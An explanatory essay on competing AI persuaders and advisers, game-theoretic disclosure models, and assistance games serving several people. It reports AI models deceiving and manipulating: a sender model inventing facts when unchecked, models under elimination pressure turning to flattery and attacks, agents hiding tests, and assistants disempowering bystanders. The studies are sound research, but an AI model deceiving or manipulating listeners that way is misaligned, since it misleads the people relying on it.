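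### Aims that are only partly opposed

An agent that is loyal to its principal takes on the principal's interests, including any the principal shares with the other side. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this with a version of the trial in which the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the judge will convict only if intelligence officers obtained the confession without torture. Both lawyers would like to keep the defendant's organisation from learning whether the officers used torture, since that would help it train its members.

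Suppose each lawyer values keeping the organisation completely unsure, rather than fully informed, as much as winning four verdicts. In the least revealing equilibrium, the judge ends up either 25% or 75% sure that the confession was legal, and she is right 75% of the time. The lawyers reveal everything if secrecy is worth no more than one verdict to them, and nothing if it is worth more than 6.25 verdicts.

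In another example, two firms advertise to one customer. Either both products are bad, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. The customer always learns whether the second firm's product is better, because the firms disagree about whether she should know this. If the products are equal in quality, she may never learn whether both are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to think they are good. Two companies' AI agents could likewise reveal every difference between their products to a regulator but say nothing about a danger that both products share.

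Even completely opposed sides can have no reason to reveal anything. Suppose an arbitrator divides £10,000 between Ruth and Omar in proportion to how likely she thinks it is that each of them owns it, and she starts out 30% sure that it is Ruth's. Ruth's payoff is linear, meaning that it rises in direct proportion to the arbitrator's belief. That belief will average 30% whatever evidence the agents present, so Ruth can expect £3,000 whether or not they reveal anything. If the arbitrator instead gives the whole sum to the more likely owner, Ruth's payoff jumps at 50%, and the agents reveal everything.

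Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that two opposed senders reveal everything in every equilibrium if and only if their payoffs are nonlinear. This condition is demanding when there are many possible states of the world, because it requires the receiver to have a different best action in every state, as Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. If a judge convicts both careless and deliberate offenders, neither lawyer has a reason to show her which kind the defendant is, but she still learns whether to convict.

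A second persuader with the same aims can leave the receiver worse off. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two senders who gain only if the receiver gets an important question right and stays undecided about a trivial one. If both senders reveal the trivial answer, neither can undo the other's disclosure, so neither gains by revealing the important answer. A single sender would have told her the important answer.

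### Evidence that one side can't reach

In the trial, the defence can investigate anything the prosecutor can, but firms often can't test each other's products before a customer chooses. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, study senders who can each reveal information only about their own proposal. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

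Suppose each of two firms has a 30% chance of having a good proposal. In equilibrium, each firm chooses a demonstration that makes the customer's estimate of that chance equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 60%. She picks the firm with the higher estimate and gets a good proposal 40% of the time, compared with 30% if she had no evidence and 51% if both firms revealed everything. With three firms, she gets a good proposal 54% of the time, compared with 30% with no evidence and 66% with full disclosure. If AI let each firm test the other's product cheaply and convincingly, the customer would not end up choosing the worse one.

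*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on what evidence each sender can obtain. In the 2016 paper, each sender can add exactly the extra evidence it wants to whatever the others present. To do this, a sender may need evidence correlated with theirs, such as a second test of the same blood sample. *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) gives examples in which an extra sender leaves the audience with less information if senders can't correlate their evidence freely, act in turn, or choose their evidence at random.

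Taking turns can leave the audience less informed, because an agent may withhold evidence to avoid what a reply would reveal. Suppose a firm's agent wants a regulator to put a warning label on a rival's product, but a ban would also destroy the firm's own business. For the rival, a ban is no worse than a warning, because either would end its sales. The regulator is 30% sure that the product is dangerous, requires a warning at 50% and bans the product at 90%. If only the firm's agent can present evidence, it uses the prosecutor's strategy and gets a warning 60% of the time. If the rival's agent can reply, it gains by revealing more whenever the regulator is about to require a warning, because the regulator then either bans the product or ends up just under 50% sure and does nothing. The chance of a ban is tiny if the regulator was 50% sure and about 40% if it was 70% sure. Any evidence strong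 enough for a warning would therefore expose the firm to a ban without ever getting it the warning, so the firm's agent shows nothing. The rival's agent has no reason to add anything, so the regulator learns nothing. If both agents had to present their evidence at the same time, full revelation would be the only equilibrium.

This problem does not arise in the original trial, where the aims are completely opposed. Even if the prosecutor goes first, he can secure 30 convictions in 100 by revealing everything, and he can't get more if the defence replies well. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) also shows that adding a sender who goes first can never reduce information, and that letting later senders speak more than once makes no difference. In that model, AI agents would gain nothing from replying to each other thousands of times.

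### What it costs to check

All these models assume that evidence is free, and AI makes this assumption more realistic. But the cost of checking matters even if nobody checks. Suppose an acquittal is worth £10,000 to a defendant. After the prosecutor presents his evidence, the defence can pay for an investigation that settles the question. If the judge is 70% sure of guilt, the investigation has a 30% chance of proving innocence, so it is worth up to £3,000 to the defence. A prosecutor who knows that it costs £3,000 will make the judge 70% sure, so the defence has nothing to gain by checking.

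| Cost of a check | Judge's belief when she convicts | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 or more | 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| £3,000 | 70% | 43 | 13 | 87 |
| £1,000 | 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |
| £100 | 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 | 99.7 |

The defence never buys the check, but as the check gets cheaper, the prosecutor has to present better evidence to deter the defence from buying it, so the judge's verdicts improve. Unlike in the council office and the ice-cream contest, making effort easier here helps people outside the dispute.

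The benefit depends on the defence's AI being good enough. Suppose a check costs £1,000 but uncovers only one false accusation in four. The prosecutor then needs to make the judge only 60% sure, and she convicts 50 people, 20 of them innocent. If the check finds only one in five, it offers no protection, and the judge is back to 70 right verdicts in 100. As in Kulveit's unequal contests, the side with the weaker AI loses, but here weak opposition also leaves the audience badly informed. A stronger prosecution makes no difference in this example, since the prosecutor could already choose any investigation he liked.

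### Tests that nobody hears about

A prosecutor's evidence persuades a judge because she knows how he obtained it. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, senders may hide results, but the receiver sees which investigations they ran, so she can draw conclusions when they withhold one. AI makes it easy to violate the assumption that she sees every investigation, because a sender can run many tests in private and show only the most favorable result.

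Suppose a test always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty and also does so for 5% of innocent people. One such result makes the judge 90% sure of guilt. Now suppose the prosecutor's agent runs a hundred independent tests like this and shows her one that points to guilt. It will find one for 99.4% of innocent defendants. If she believes it ran only one test, she convicts almost everyone and is right about 30% of the time. If she knows about the other 99, the result is almost no evidence of guilt, so she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor then wins no convictions, so he would gain by proving that his agent ran only one test. A court could require each side's agent to register its tests in advance or hand over a complete log.

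Collina, Goel and colleagues treat an AI company as committed once it fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and releases it. They show that if a suitable mixture of competing providers' aims matches the user's, the providers can serve the user as well as a loyal adviser would. This assumption about commitment fits a public chatbot, because users can learn from experience how it behaves. It fits a persuader deployed for a single case less well, because its owner can give it new instructions that the audience never sees.

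The models also assume that agents can't forge evidence. An agent loyal to one side has no built-in reason to be honest with the audience. If it can produce fake documents that a judge can't tell from real ones, the judge has to ignore both.

### An audience that can't read everything

The receiver in these models takes in all the evidence without effort, so a sender can't drown out the other side with useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica list this among the assumptions their main results need. Suppose one document would settle each case, but it reaches the judge in an unsorted pile of 5,000, and she has time to read 50. She finds it 1% of the time. Otherwise, she keeps her original belief that the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and acquits, so she is right about 70% of the time. The side that the document would hurt can cause this by adding more documents to the pile, which AI makes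 almost free.

A court can defend against this by limiting how many documents each side may pick for the judge to read, for example to ten. The side that the decisive document helps will include it, as long as that side knows about it. A public consultation is harder to protect, because a limit on each side's messages doesn't work if nobody can tell which side sent them. One persuader can send messages under thousands of names, as broadband companies did in the American dispute over internet rules.

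More evidence can also hurt an audience that has time to read it all. Wu and Ye mention an experiment by Battaglini and colleagues in which adding committees did not give a legislature significantly more information. The researchers explained this by saying that extra information tended to confuse the legislature. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that even a perfectly rational receiver can be worse off with more senders or better outside information, because in some settings the senders respond by revealing less.

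### Why have advocates at all?

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a similar question, but with interested parties who already have the facts and can keep quiet but can't lie. A sceptical audience may need only one such party, because it can treat silence as a sign that the facts are unfavourable. Silence can mislead a less sophisticated audience, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, each will bring up what the other leaves out. Opposing AI persuaders are therefore most useful to people who would not think to ask what a single persuader had left out. Gentzkow and Kamenica's senders, by contrast, start with no private facts and choose what to find out.

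In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason for having advocates, based on the effort of finding evidence. Suppose an authority is considering a change in either of two opposite directions. Looking for evidence for one direction costs an investigator £300 worth of effort and succeeds half the time. The authority makes a change if it has evidence for only one direction, and otherwise leaves things as they are. It can't see how hard anyone searched, so it bases investigators' pay on its decision.

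If the authority pays one investigator a bonus whenever it makes a change, searching for evidence on one side gives the investigator a 50% chance of earning the bonus. Searching on both sides also gives a 50% chance, because evidence found on both sides cancels out, so no bonus can make the second search worthwhile. If the authority instead hires two advocates and pays each only when their own side wins, each has a 25% chance of winning if they search and no chance if they don't. A bonus of £1,200 is then enough to get both advocates to search.

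A loyal AI agent doesn't need a bonus to search for evidence, so an authority with such an agent could have it search on both sides. This removes Dewatripont and Tirole's reason for hiring advocates. The authority still needs to hear from the parties themselves when they control the evidence, because Nadia's agent won't give the council a document that helps Leo.

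## Does competition between AI advisers protect the listener?

The judge in the trial heard from two sides with opposite aims, but people who ask AI systems for advice will often deal with companies whose aims partly match their own. For example, a drug company's AI system may recommend good treatments in general but lean towards the company's own drug. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues prove that several such advisers can serve a listener almost as well as one loyal adviser if some weighted average of the advisers' goals is close to the listener's.

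### A doctor and two drug companies

Mira is a doctor who must choose between drugs A and B. Only one of them works for each patient, and she gets a payoff of 1 if she prescribes that one and 0 otherwise. Each drug's maker runs an AI adviser that can tell which drug works. Each adviser also gets a payoff of 1 for a correct prescription, plus 2 whenever Mira prescribes its company's drug.

| What Mira does | Mira | A's adviser | B's adviser | Advisers' average |
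|---|---|---|---|---|
| prescribes A, and A works | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| prescribes B, and B works | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| prescribes A, but B works | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| prescribes B, but A works | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Neither adviser always prefers what is best for Mira. A's adviser gets a payoff of 2 from a useless prescription of A but only 1 from a correct prescription of B. But the average of the two advisers' payoffs is always Mira's payoff plus 1, because one company's gain in sales is the other's loss.

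Suppose drug A works for 30 patients in every 100. If Mira consulted only A's adviser, it would use the prosecutor's strategy and recommend A for those 30 and for 30 of the others. If she consulted only B's adviser, it would say nothing, because she would already prescribe B to everyone. If both do this when she consults them together, she is right for 70 patients in 100, the same as without advice.

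B's adviser can do better by telling Mira the truth about every patient. Its average payoff then rises from 1.5 to 2.4, while the average payoff of A's adviser falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The two advisers gain 0.3 on average, and Mira also gains 0.3 because she goes from being right 70% of the time to being right every time.

By the same argument, an arrangement is not an equilibrium if Mira does worse in it than she could. If any adviser switched to telling her the truth, her payoff and the advisers' average payoff would both rise, so at least one adviser would gain from switching.

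Collina and colleagues call the condition behind this argument market alignment. It requires weights *w*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

*w*₁ × (first adviser's payoff) + … + *w*ₖ × (last adviser's payoff) + *c*

is within ε of the listener's payoff for every action and every state of the world. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the advisers' payoffs. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the gap is never more than 0.05, the listener loses at most twice that, or 0.1, compared with having a perfectly loyal adviser. Nobody has to know the weights, because only the proof uses them.

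### What the guarantees assume

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the guarantee. All three assume that companies commit to how their advisers behave, that the advisers have the same information, and that the listener understands their behavior. Each version holds in every equilibrium, whereas full revelation by opposed senders requires extra conditions when there are many possible states of the world.

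In the simplest version, Mira talks to all the advisers and always takes the best action given what she has learned. The model also assumes that it makes no difference which adviser decides to serve her perfectly. This holds if each of them can lead her to the best action, for instance by passing on everything it knows.

Another version requires only that a loyal adviser could teach her roughly how good each action is. But she has to report her honest estimates in every round of conversation and choose at random, with better actions more likely. Random choice helps because small differences in her beliefs then cause only small differences in her actions. Her information and the advisers' must also overlap, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. This guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. Even if the weighted average matches her payoff exactly and she has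 only two options, the formula gives more than a trillion trillion rounds as the number needed to guarantee that she loses at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Far fewer rounds might be enough in real conversations, but the theorem does not prove this.

In the version with the fewest assumptions, Mira tries all the advisers and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might after a trial period. She would choose an adviser that offered her the best possible service, and the result would be the same whichever adviser it was. The companies care what she prescribes even if she doesn't choose them.

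In every version, the protection depends on companies responding to one another. If each adviser behaves as though it were the only one, Mira is right for 70 patients in 100 however carefully she combines their advice. Collina and colleagues give a similar example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Asking several chatbots the same question therefore protects someone only if the companies behind them adjust to what their rivals reveal.

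### How many advisers does it take?

Zero-sum sales are one reason why the condition might hold. Another is that developers may all try to build a loyal adviser and miss in different directions. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group of advisers will come close to the listener's goals. For *k* advisers with equal weights, the chance that their average is off by more than ε for one combination of action and state is at most 2*e* to the power −2*k*ε². Each extra adviser cuts this chance by the same proportion, so covering many more combinations takes only a few more advisers. The formula gives these numbers for a 95% chance of success:

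| Combinations of action and state | Advisers needed for a gap of at most 0.1 | Advisers needed for a gap of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 | 1,659 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 2,580 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 | 3,501 |

Making the problem 10,000 times larger roughly doubles the number of advisers needed, but halving the gap quadruples it. These numbers are far higher than the number of companies that build leading AI models. However, they are upper limits, and fewer advisers may be enough if the weights are unequal.

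Collina and colleagues tested this with language models. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person would and treated the ratings as the listener's goals. They created 100 advisers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average of all 100 had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's, and about 71% lower when the target was real viewers' average ratings of films. But for films, a plain average of the advisers was worse than the best single adviser, which suggests that they shared many errors. The independence assumed in the table therefore did not hold, although a well-chosen weighted average still helped.

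They also compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of individual Americans. A mixture again came closer to people's views than any single model, and the fit generally improved as they added models. All these tests measure average error, but the theorems depend on the largest error over all outcomes, which could be much bigger.

To see what happens in equilibrium, the researchers simulated small markets with up to six advisers, in which the listener chose one. Advisers took turns making offers that were better for themselves and for the listener, until none could gain by making another. The listener never did worse than the theorem guaranteed and often did better. Adding a second adviser usually improved the listener's outcome significantly. A program computed the advisers' strategies, so the simulations test the theory but don't show how companies or language models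 would behave.

### Many listeners and personal advice

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask whether one market can serve listeners who want different things. They find that the answer can depend on whether advisers treat each person separately.

Suppose Ann and Bea each own a fishing boat, and each morning the fish are in one of 100 places. A boat earns £1,000 if it goes to the right place and nothing if it goes to a wrong one, while a day in port mending nets is worth £50. Without advice, neither owner knows where the fish are, so both would stay in port. Two AI advisers know where the fish are. Ann's fish buyer runs one of them, which gains 1 if Ann finds the fish and 3 if Bea stays in port. Bea's buyer runs the other, which gains 1 if Bea finds the fish and 3 if Ann stays in port.

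If advisers must give everyone the same answers, as with a model that anyone can download, telling one owner means telling both. An adviser gets 1 if it reveals the place and 3 if both advisers stay silent. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and Ann and Bea earn £50 each instead of £1,000.

If advisers can answer each person differently, Ann's buyer can tell only Ann, and Bea's can tell only Bea:

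| | Bea's buyer tells Bea | Bea's buyer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's buyer tells Ann** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Ann's buyer stays silent** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each buyer gains 1 by telling its own customer, whatever the other does. The buyers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and this time their customers benefit from it. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which competing firms that can charge each customer a different price drive prices down.

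The general theorem for personal advice requires each adviser's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each listener. Each listener's payoff must be close to a weighted mix of the advisers' parts for that listener. Every listener then does nearly as well as with a loyal adviser that has the information the competing advisers share. This guarantee still holds if a new listener arrives, whatever the newcomer's preferences. If advisers must treat everyone alike, one newcomer can break the guarantee for the others, because an adviser may say nothing to keep the newcomer uninformed.

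Personalisation helps listeners here only because advisers compete. Earlier research on a single persuader found that private messages let it exploit each listener separately. The theorem also assumes that listeners see through any manipulation, but a system that knows a person well might manipulate them better.

A stricter condition requires each adviser's payoff to be a mixture of the listeners' payoffs. It protects listeners even without personalisation, provided that advisers can reveal everything they know. In survey data, with demographic groups as the listeners and language models as the advisers, the error was 30% to 40% larger for this condition than for the less strict one. Among political groups, people who described themselves as very conservative were consistently the hardest to match.

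### When every adviser leans the same way

Competition stops helping if the advisers share a bias. Suppose Mira's two drug companies merge, and each adviser's payoff now includes a bonus of 2 whenever she prescribes either drug. Suppose also that 30 of every 100 patients now need a drug and the rest need nothing. Any weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is still biased towards prescribing. Both advisers can recommend a drug for the 30 who need it and for 30 who don't, and neither gains by correcting the other. Mira is then right for 70 patients in 100, the same as if she never prescribed anything. Adding a hundred more advisers with the same bias would not change this. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, but the advisers have no incentive to move to it.

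The same could happen with general-purpose chatbots. If every chatbot company gains when people rely on chatbots more, none has a reason to tell users that they would be better off asking a friend.

If Mira also has an AI agent whose payoffs match hers, the condition holds exactly, whatever the other advisers want, with a weight of 1 on her agent and 0 on all the others. But the guarantee then adds very little. In the version for advisers with different information, it ensures only that Mira does at least as well as she would with her own agent alone, which she could achieve by ignoring everyone else. If her agent knows less than the drug companies' advisers, she is guaranteed only the benefit of what her agent knows.

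It also relies on Mira listening to the right adviser. She knows which agent is loyal and gives every claim the weight it deserves, so even a skilled speaker can persuade her only with evidence. Whether people can rely on a loyal agent depends partly on how easily a skilled speaker can persuade them without evidence.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI persuaded people more effectively than both laypeople and elite competitive debaters. It also compared the AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The conversations were in text, which may have kept the canvassers from using some of their in-person skills.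 A further study compared how well the AI and the canvassers raised real money for charity.

The result suggests that a human adviser could struggle to protect someone from an AI persuader on the other side. If the effects simply added up, a person who heard an AI on one side and a canvasser on the other would still move 5.9 points towards the AI's side. That person would not necessarily have been misled, since people may change their minds for good reasons.

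Two equally persuasive AI systems could cancel out, leaving the listener's opinion where it started. This would protect the listener much less than full revelation. Which outcome occurs depends on how far AI systems persuade with evidence the listener can check. The canvasser study cannot settle this because it measures the effect of one conversation partner at a time.

### Can a loyal agent do the listening?

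Mira could also let her own agent talk to the other advisers and report back to her. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests how well AI systems judge one another's claims. In its game, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and tries to make a good impression. A receiver reads the sender's message and estimates all the facts. It can check only half of them, and each check reduces its payoff. The sender receives a penalty if a check proves that it lied. Five language models played both roles against one another.

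Models that were good at persuading tended to be poor at judging. On a scale from −1 to 1, Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 0.52 as a sender, close to the best score, but only 0.38 as a receiver. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest score as a sender (0.45) and nearly the highest as a receiver (0.55). GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast were exceptions that did fairly well in both roles. The most persuasive model may not be the best choice for a person who wants a loyal agent to assess other people's claims.

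The weakest receiver, GPT-4.1-mini, averaged −0.09, although its judgement was nearly as accurate as the others'. With 12 facts, its accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for the other models. It lost because it spent more than twice as much on checks as any other model. A weaker agent may therefore be able to resist good persuaders if checks cost little, which fits the trial in which lower checking costs forced the prosecutor to present better evidence.

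Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could check, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. The receiver judged worst when it could check nothing, and the sender invented and exaggerated much more in that condition. The receiver judged best when it automatically saw the truth about every claim. The sender then largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. A rival adviser could supply the missing facts, but the game had only one sender.

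### What rivalry does to the arguments

Having a rival may also change how an adviser argues. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had groups of AI models discuss a task over several rounds. In some debates, they told each model that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. One task was to write short essays arguing for a position on a social issue.

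With four leading models, this pressure reduced the essays' factual accuracy from 0.50 to 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale. A separate AI system rated the essays for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, and the combined score rose from 0.27 to 1.18. The effect was much smaller on questions with a definite answer, where the combined score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and the share of correct answers fell from 24% to 20%.

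The threat was artificial, and the models competed for a prize but did not represent different interests. Still, the experiment points to a weakness in the theory. Boasting does not work on the listener in Collina and colleagues' model, who draws the right conclusion from everything she hears. It may work on real people, in which case competition would reward it.

How the listener responds matters too. When Ma and colleagues added a judge that gave objective comments after each round, the score for bad behaviour in the essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71 and factual accuracy rose. But the share of correct answers to the factual questions fell from 20% to 10% with the objective judge. A judge that favoured particular models regardless of what they wrote encouraged flattery.

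These debates had no human audience, while the people in the canvasser study heard from only one persuader. A direct test would put two opposing AI persuaders in front of the same people. Wu and Ye's experiment had that structure, with students in place of AI systems, but the students knew exactly how reliable the evidence was, so the experiment didn't test whether people can tell good evidence from skilful argument.

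## How do models of AI assistants treat more than one person?

The models so far assume that a loyal agent knows what its principal wants. In practice an agent has to learn this, and an assistance game includes that learning in the model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person and a robot who act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which is the person's. Only the person knows how that payoff depends on what happens. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it by watching the person. If it sees somebody make coffee every morning, it learns to bring that person coffee, but it does not start wanting coffee itself.

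In one of the paper's examples, a person values a staple at 51p and a paperclip at 49p. The robot knows only that the two values add up to £1, and at first it considers every split equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If only the person's own items counted, two staples would be the best choice, at £1.02. But the robot would then conclude that the person much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth £45.90. If the person instead makes one of each, worth £1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth £50, so the person loses 2p on their own items and gains £4.10 on the robot's.

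In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 45p and 55p. The person teaches and the robot learns without being told to, because they share a payoff.

The idea also works in richer settings. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a player build a house in a game based on Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house they finished from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player knocked out one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

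A person and an assistant with identical aims can still fall short of the best result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person whose wishes may change from round to round and an assistant that sees only the person's actions. The paper's learning methods eventually earn at least 63% of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. It also proves that no reasonably fast method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

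### One assistant for several people

In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot acts for several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed it in a second paper with the same main title. The robot tries to maximise some measure of everyone's welfare, such as the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares only about their own payoff and so has a reason to mislead the robot.

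Hana and Sam share a flat and a robot, which divides its time between cooking and cleaning. It watches each of them do an hour of housework and copies the average split. Hana wants it to spend 60% of its time cooking, and Sam wants 20%. If both demonstrate the split they want, the robot cooks for 40% of its time. But if Hana spends her whole hour cooking, the average rises to the 60% she wants. Sam's best response is then to only clean, so the robot cooks for 50% of its time and doesn't learn what either person wants.

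Hana found her demonstration by doubling her ideal and subtracting what Sam showed (2 × 60 − 20 = 100). Fickinger and colleagues show that the most useful misleading demonstration against a widely used family of learning methods can be computed quickly, so computational difficulty does not protect these methods from manipulation.

A smarter robot would not solve the general problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people can have any preferences, a method of choosing among outcomes that gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do must either let one person decide or allow at most two outcomes. In 1978 he extended the theorem to methods that involve chance, showing that those with this property must be lotteries over similarly limited methods.

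Hana and Sam's case is easier because each has one ideal and dislikes the result more the further it is from that ideal. The robot could copy whichever of them cooks less. Neither would then gain by exaggerating, but the result would always favour the one who wants less cooking. Fickinger and colleagues think preferences about real tasks often don't fit this pattern.

One example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users' messages. Pranksters fed it extreme material, and in less than a day it was mixing racist remarks into its posts. Part of the trouble was that the pranksters gave up nothing by sending such messages.

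### When misleading the assistant has a price

Fickinger and colleagues study what happens when people get real payoffs from the choices they demonstrate to a robot. In their "bandit" game, named after slot machines, each option is like a lever. The robot lets each person choose several times and carries out each choice. It sees the choices but not the payoffs, and at the end it picks one option for everybody.

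Suppose the robot cooks several dinners for each of three flatmates, Hana, Sam and Jo, who choose their own dishes. It then counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and cooks the winning dish once for all three, breaking ties at random. Hana gets a payoff of 10 from curry, 9 from pasta and 0 from soup. Sam always chooses pasta and Jo always chooses soup. If Hana mostly chooses curry, there is a three-way tie and she can expect 6.33 from the shared dinner. If she mostly chooses pasta, it wins and she gets 9, so she gains 2.67 from the shared dinner by misleading the robot.

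But to make the robot believe that she prefers pasta, Hana has to eat it at more than half of her own dinners, losing 1 each time. With three dinners, two must be pasta, and she still gains by misleading the robot. With five, three must be pasta, and she no longer gains. The paper's general theorem guarantees that with more than 20 dinners, Hana would do best to choose curry at least half the time, however the others behaved.

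The second paper considers three voters choosing among three dishes, with payoffs that add up to the same total for each person. If choosing is only a vote, then for a third of all possible preferences, a voter's best choice depends on what the others do. If each voter also eats one dinner of the dish they vote for, that share falls to a ninth.

Even when people choose honestly, their choices may not reveal a good compromise. Suppose Sam gets 6 from curry, 4 from pasta and 0 from soup, and Jo gets the reverse. Pasta gives them 8 in total and each of the other dishes gives them 6, but neither would ever choose pasta. Fickinger and colleagues propose serving each person each dish only once, so that people choose dishes in order of preference. The robot then learns how people rank the dishes but not how strongly they prefer one to another, and the guarantee on total welfare gets weaker as the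 number of dishes grows.

The second paper calls a game "collegial" if people obtain enough of their payoff through their own work. In its model, a person maximises

β × (payoff from the person's own demonstration) + (payoff from what the robot then does)

Suppose each person makes one choice, the robot makes one choice, and payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. If β is greater than *M*, each person does best to act as they would without the robot, whatever rule the robot uses to combine what it sees. A misleading choice lowers a person's payoff by at least β, and the robot's choice can raise it by at most *M*. If payoffs can differ by as little as 0.1, β must be greater than 10*M* for the same result to hold.

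These conditions are demanding. In one of the paper's simulations, a person stopped misleading the robot only when β rose above about 100. As assistants do more of the work, the consequences of people's own choices shrink relative to those of the robot's, so β falls and people have more reason to mislead the robot. A large β also discourages useful teaching. In the office-supplies example, the person gave up 2p to gain £4.10, and would stop doing so if the 2p counted more than 205 times as much.

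### People who expect different things

People who share an assistant may also disagree about facts. John Harsanyi showed that when people have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs with fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that if their beliefs differ, the weights must change. Each time the assistant observes something, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to the observation.

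Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that then happens while the other gives it 0.4. Their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or two-thirds and one-third once rescaled to add up to 1. After five such observations, the better forecaster has 97% of the weight.

Two people who disagree about the facts may both want their shared robot to bet on who is right. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a payoff of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. A robot that gives their payoffs fixed equal weights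 would always halve the cake, because halving gives a weighted total of 20 and giving one person the whole cake gives 15. Critch and Russell show that no other fixed weights would make the robot divide the cake by color either.

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake's colour. Whatever the colour, their bet produces a total payoff of 30, while halving the cake would have produced 40. The result is useful only if both people keep to the agreement, and the loser has a motive to back out. It also assumes that each knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Critch lists further problems, including people who misstate their beliefs to get a better deal. Someone with poorer forecasts would gradually lose influence over a shared machine under a rule they had agreed to at the start.

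### One assistant, one user and a bystander

Many assistants will serve one person in a place that other people also use. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures the effect on those other people by their empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about the state of the world a few steps later. Suppose someone can step in four directions, each leading to a different square, and chooses each equally often. Their new position reveals which move they made, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, two of the moves leave them where they were, and their empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is zero.

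Empowerment depends on control as well as access. If a robot carried someone to every square of the grid in an order the robot chose, that person would have zero empowerment.

In the study, an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's empowerment over time is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant. The study's theorem concerns actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's. If a trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses outweigh anything the bystander gains in other ways, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. For example, if 20 extra actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.1 bits and other changes give back at most 1.5 bits, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows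 that disempowerment depends on the assistant's choices as well as on how cramped the environment is.

The researchers tested this in simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. For each set of abilities, they generated 100 layouts and counted those in which the bystander lost empowerment.

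| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
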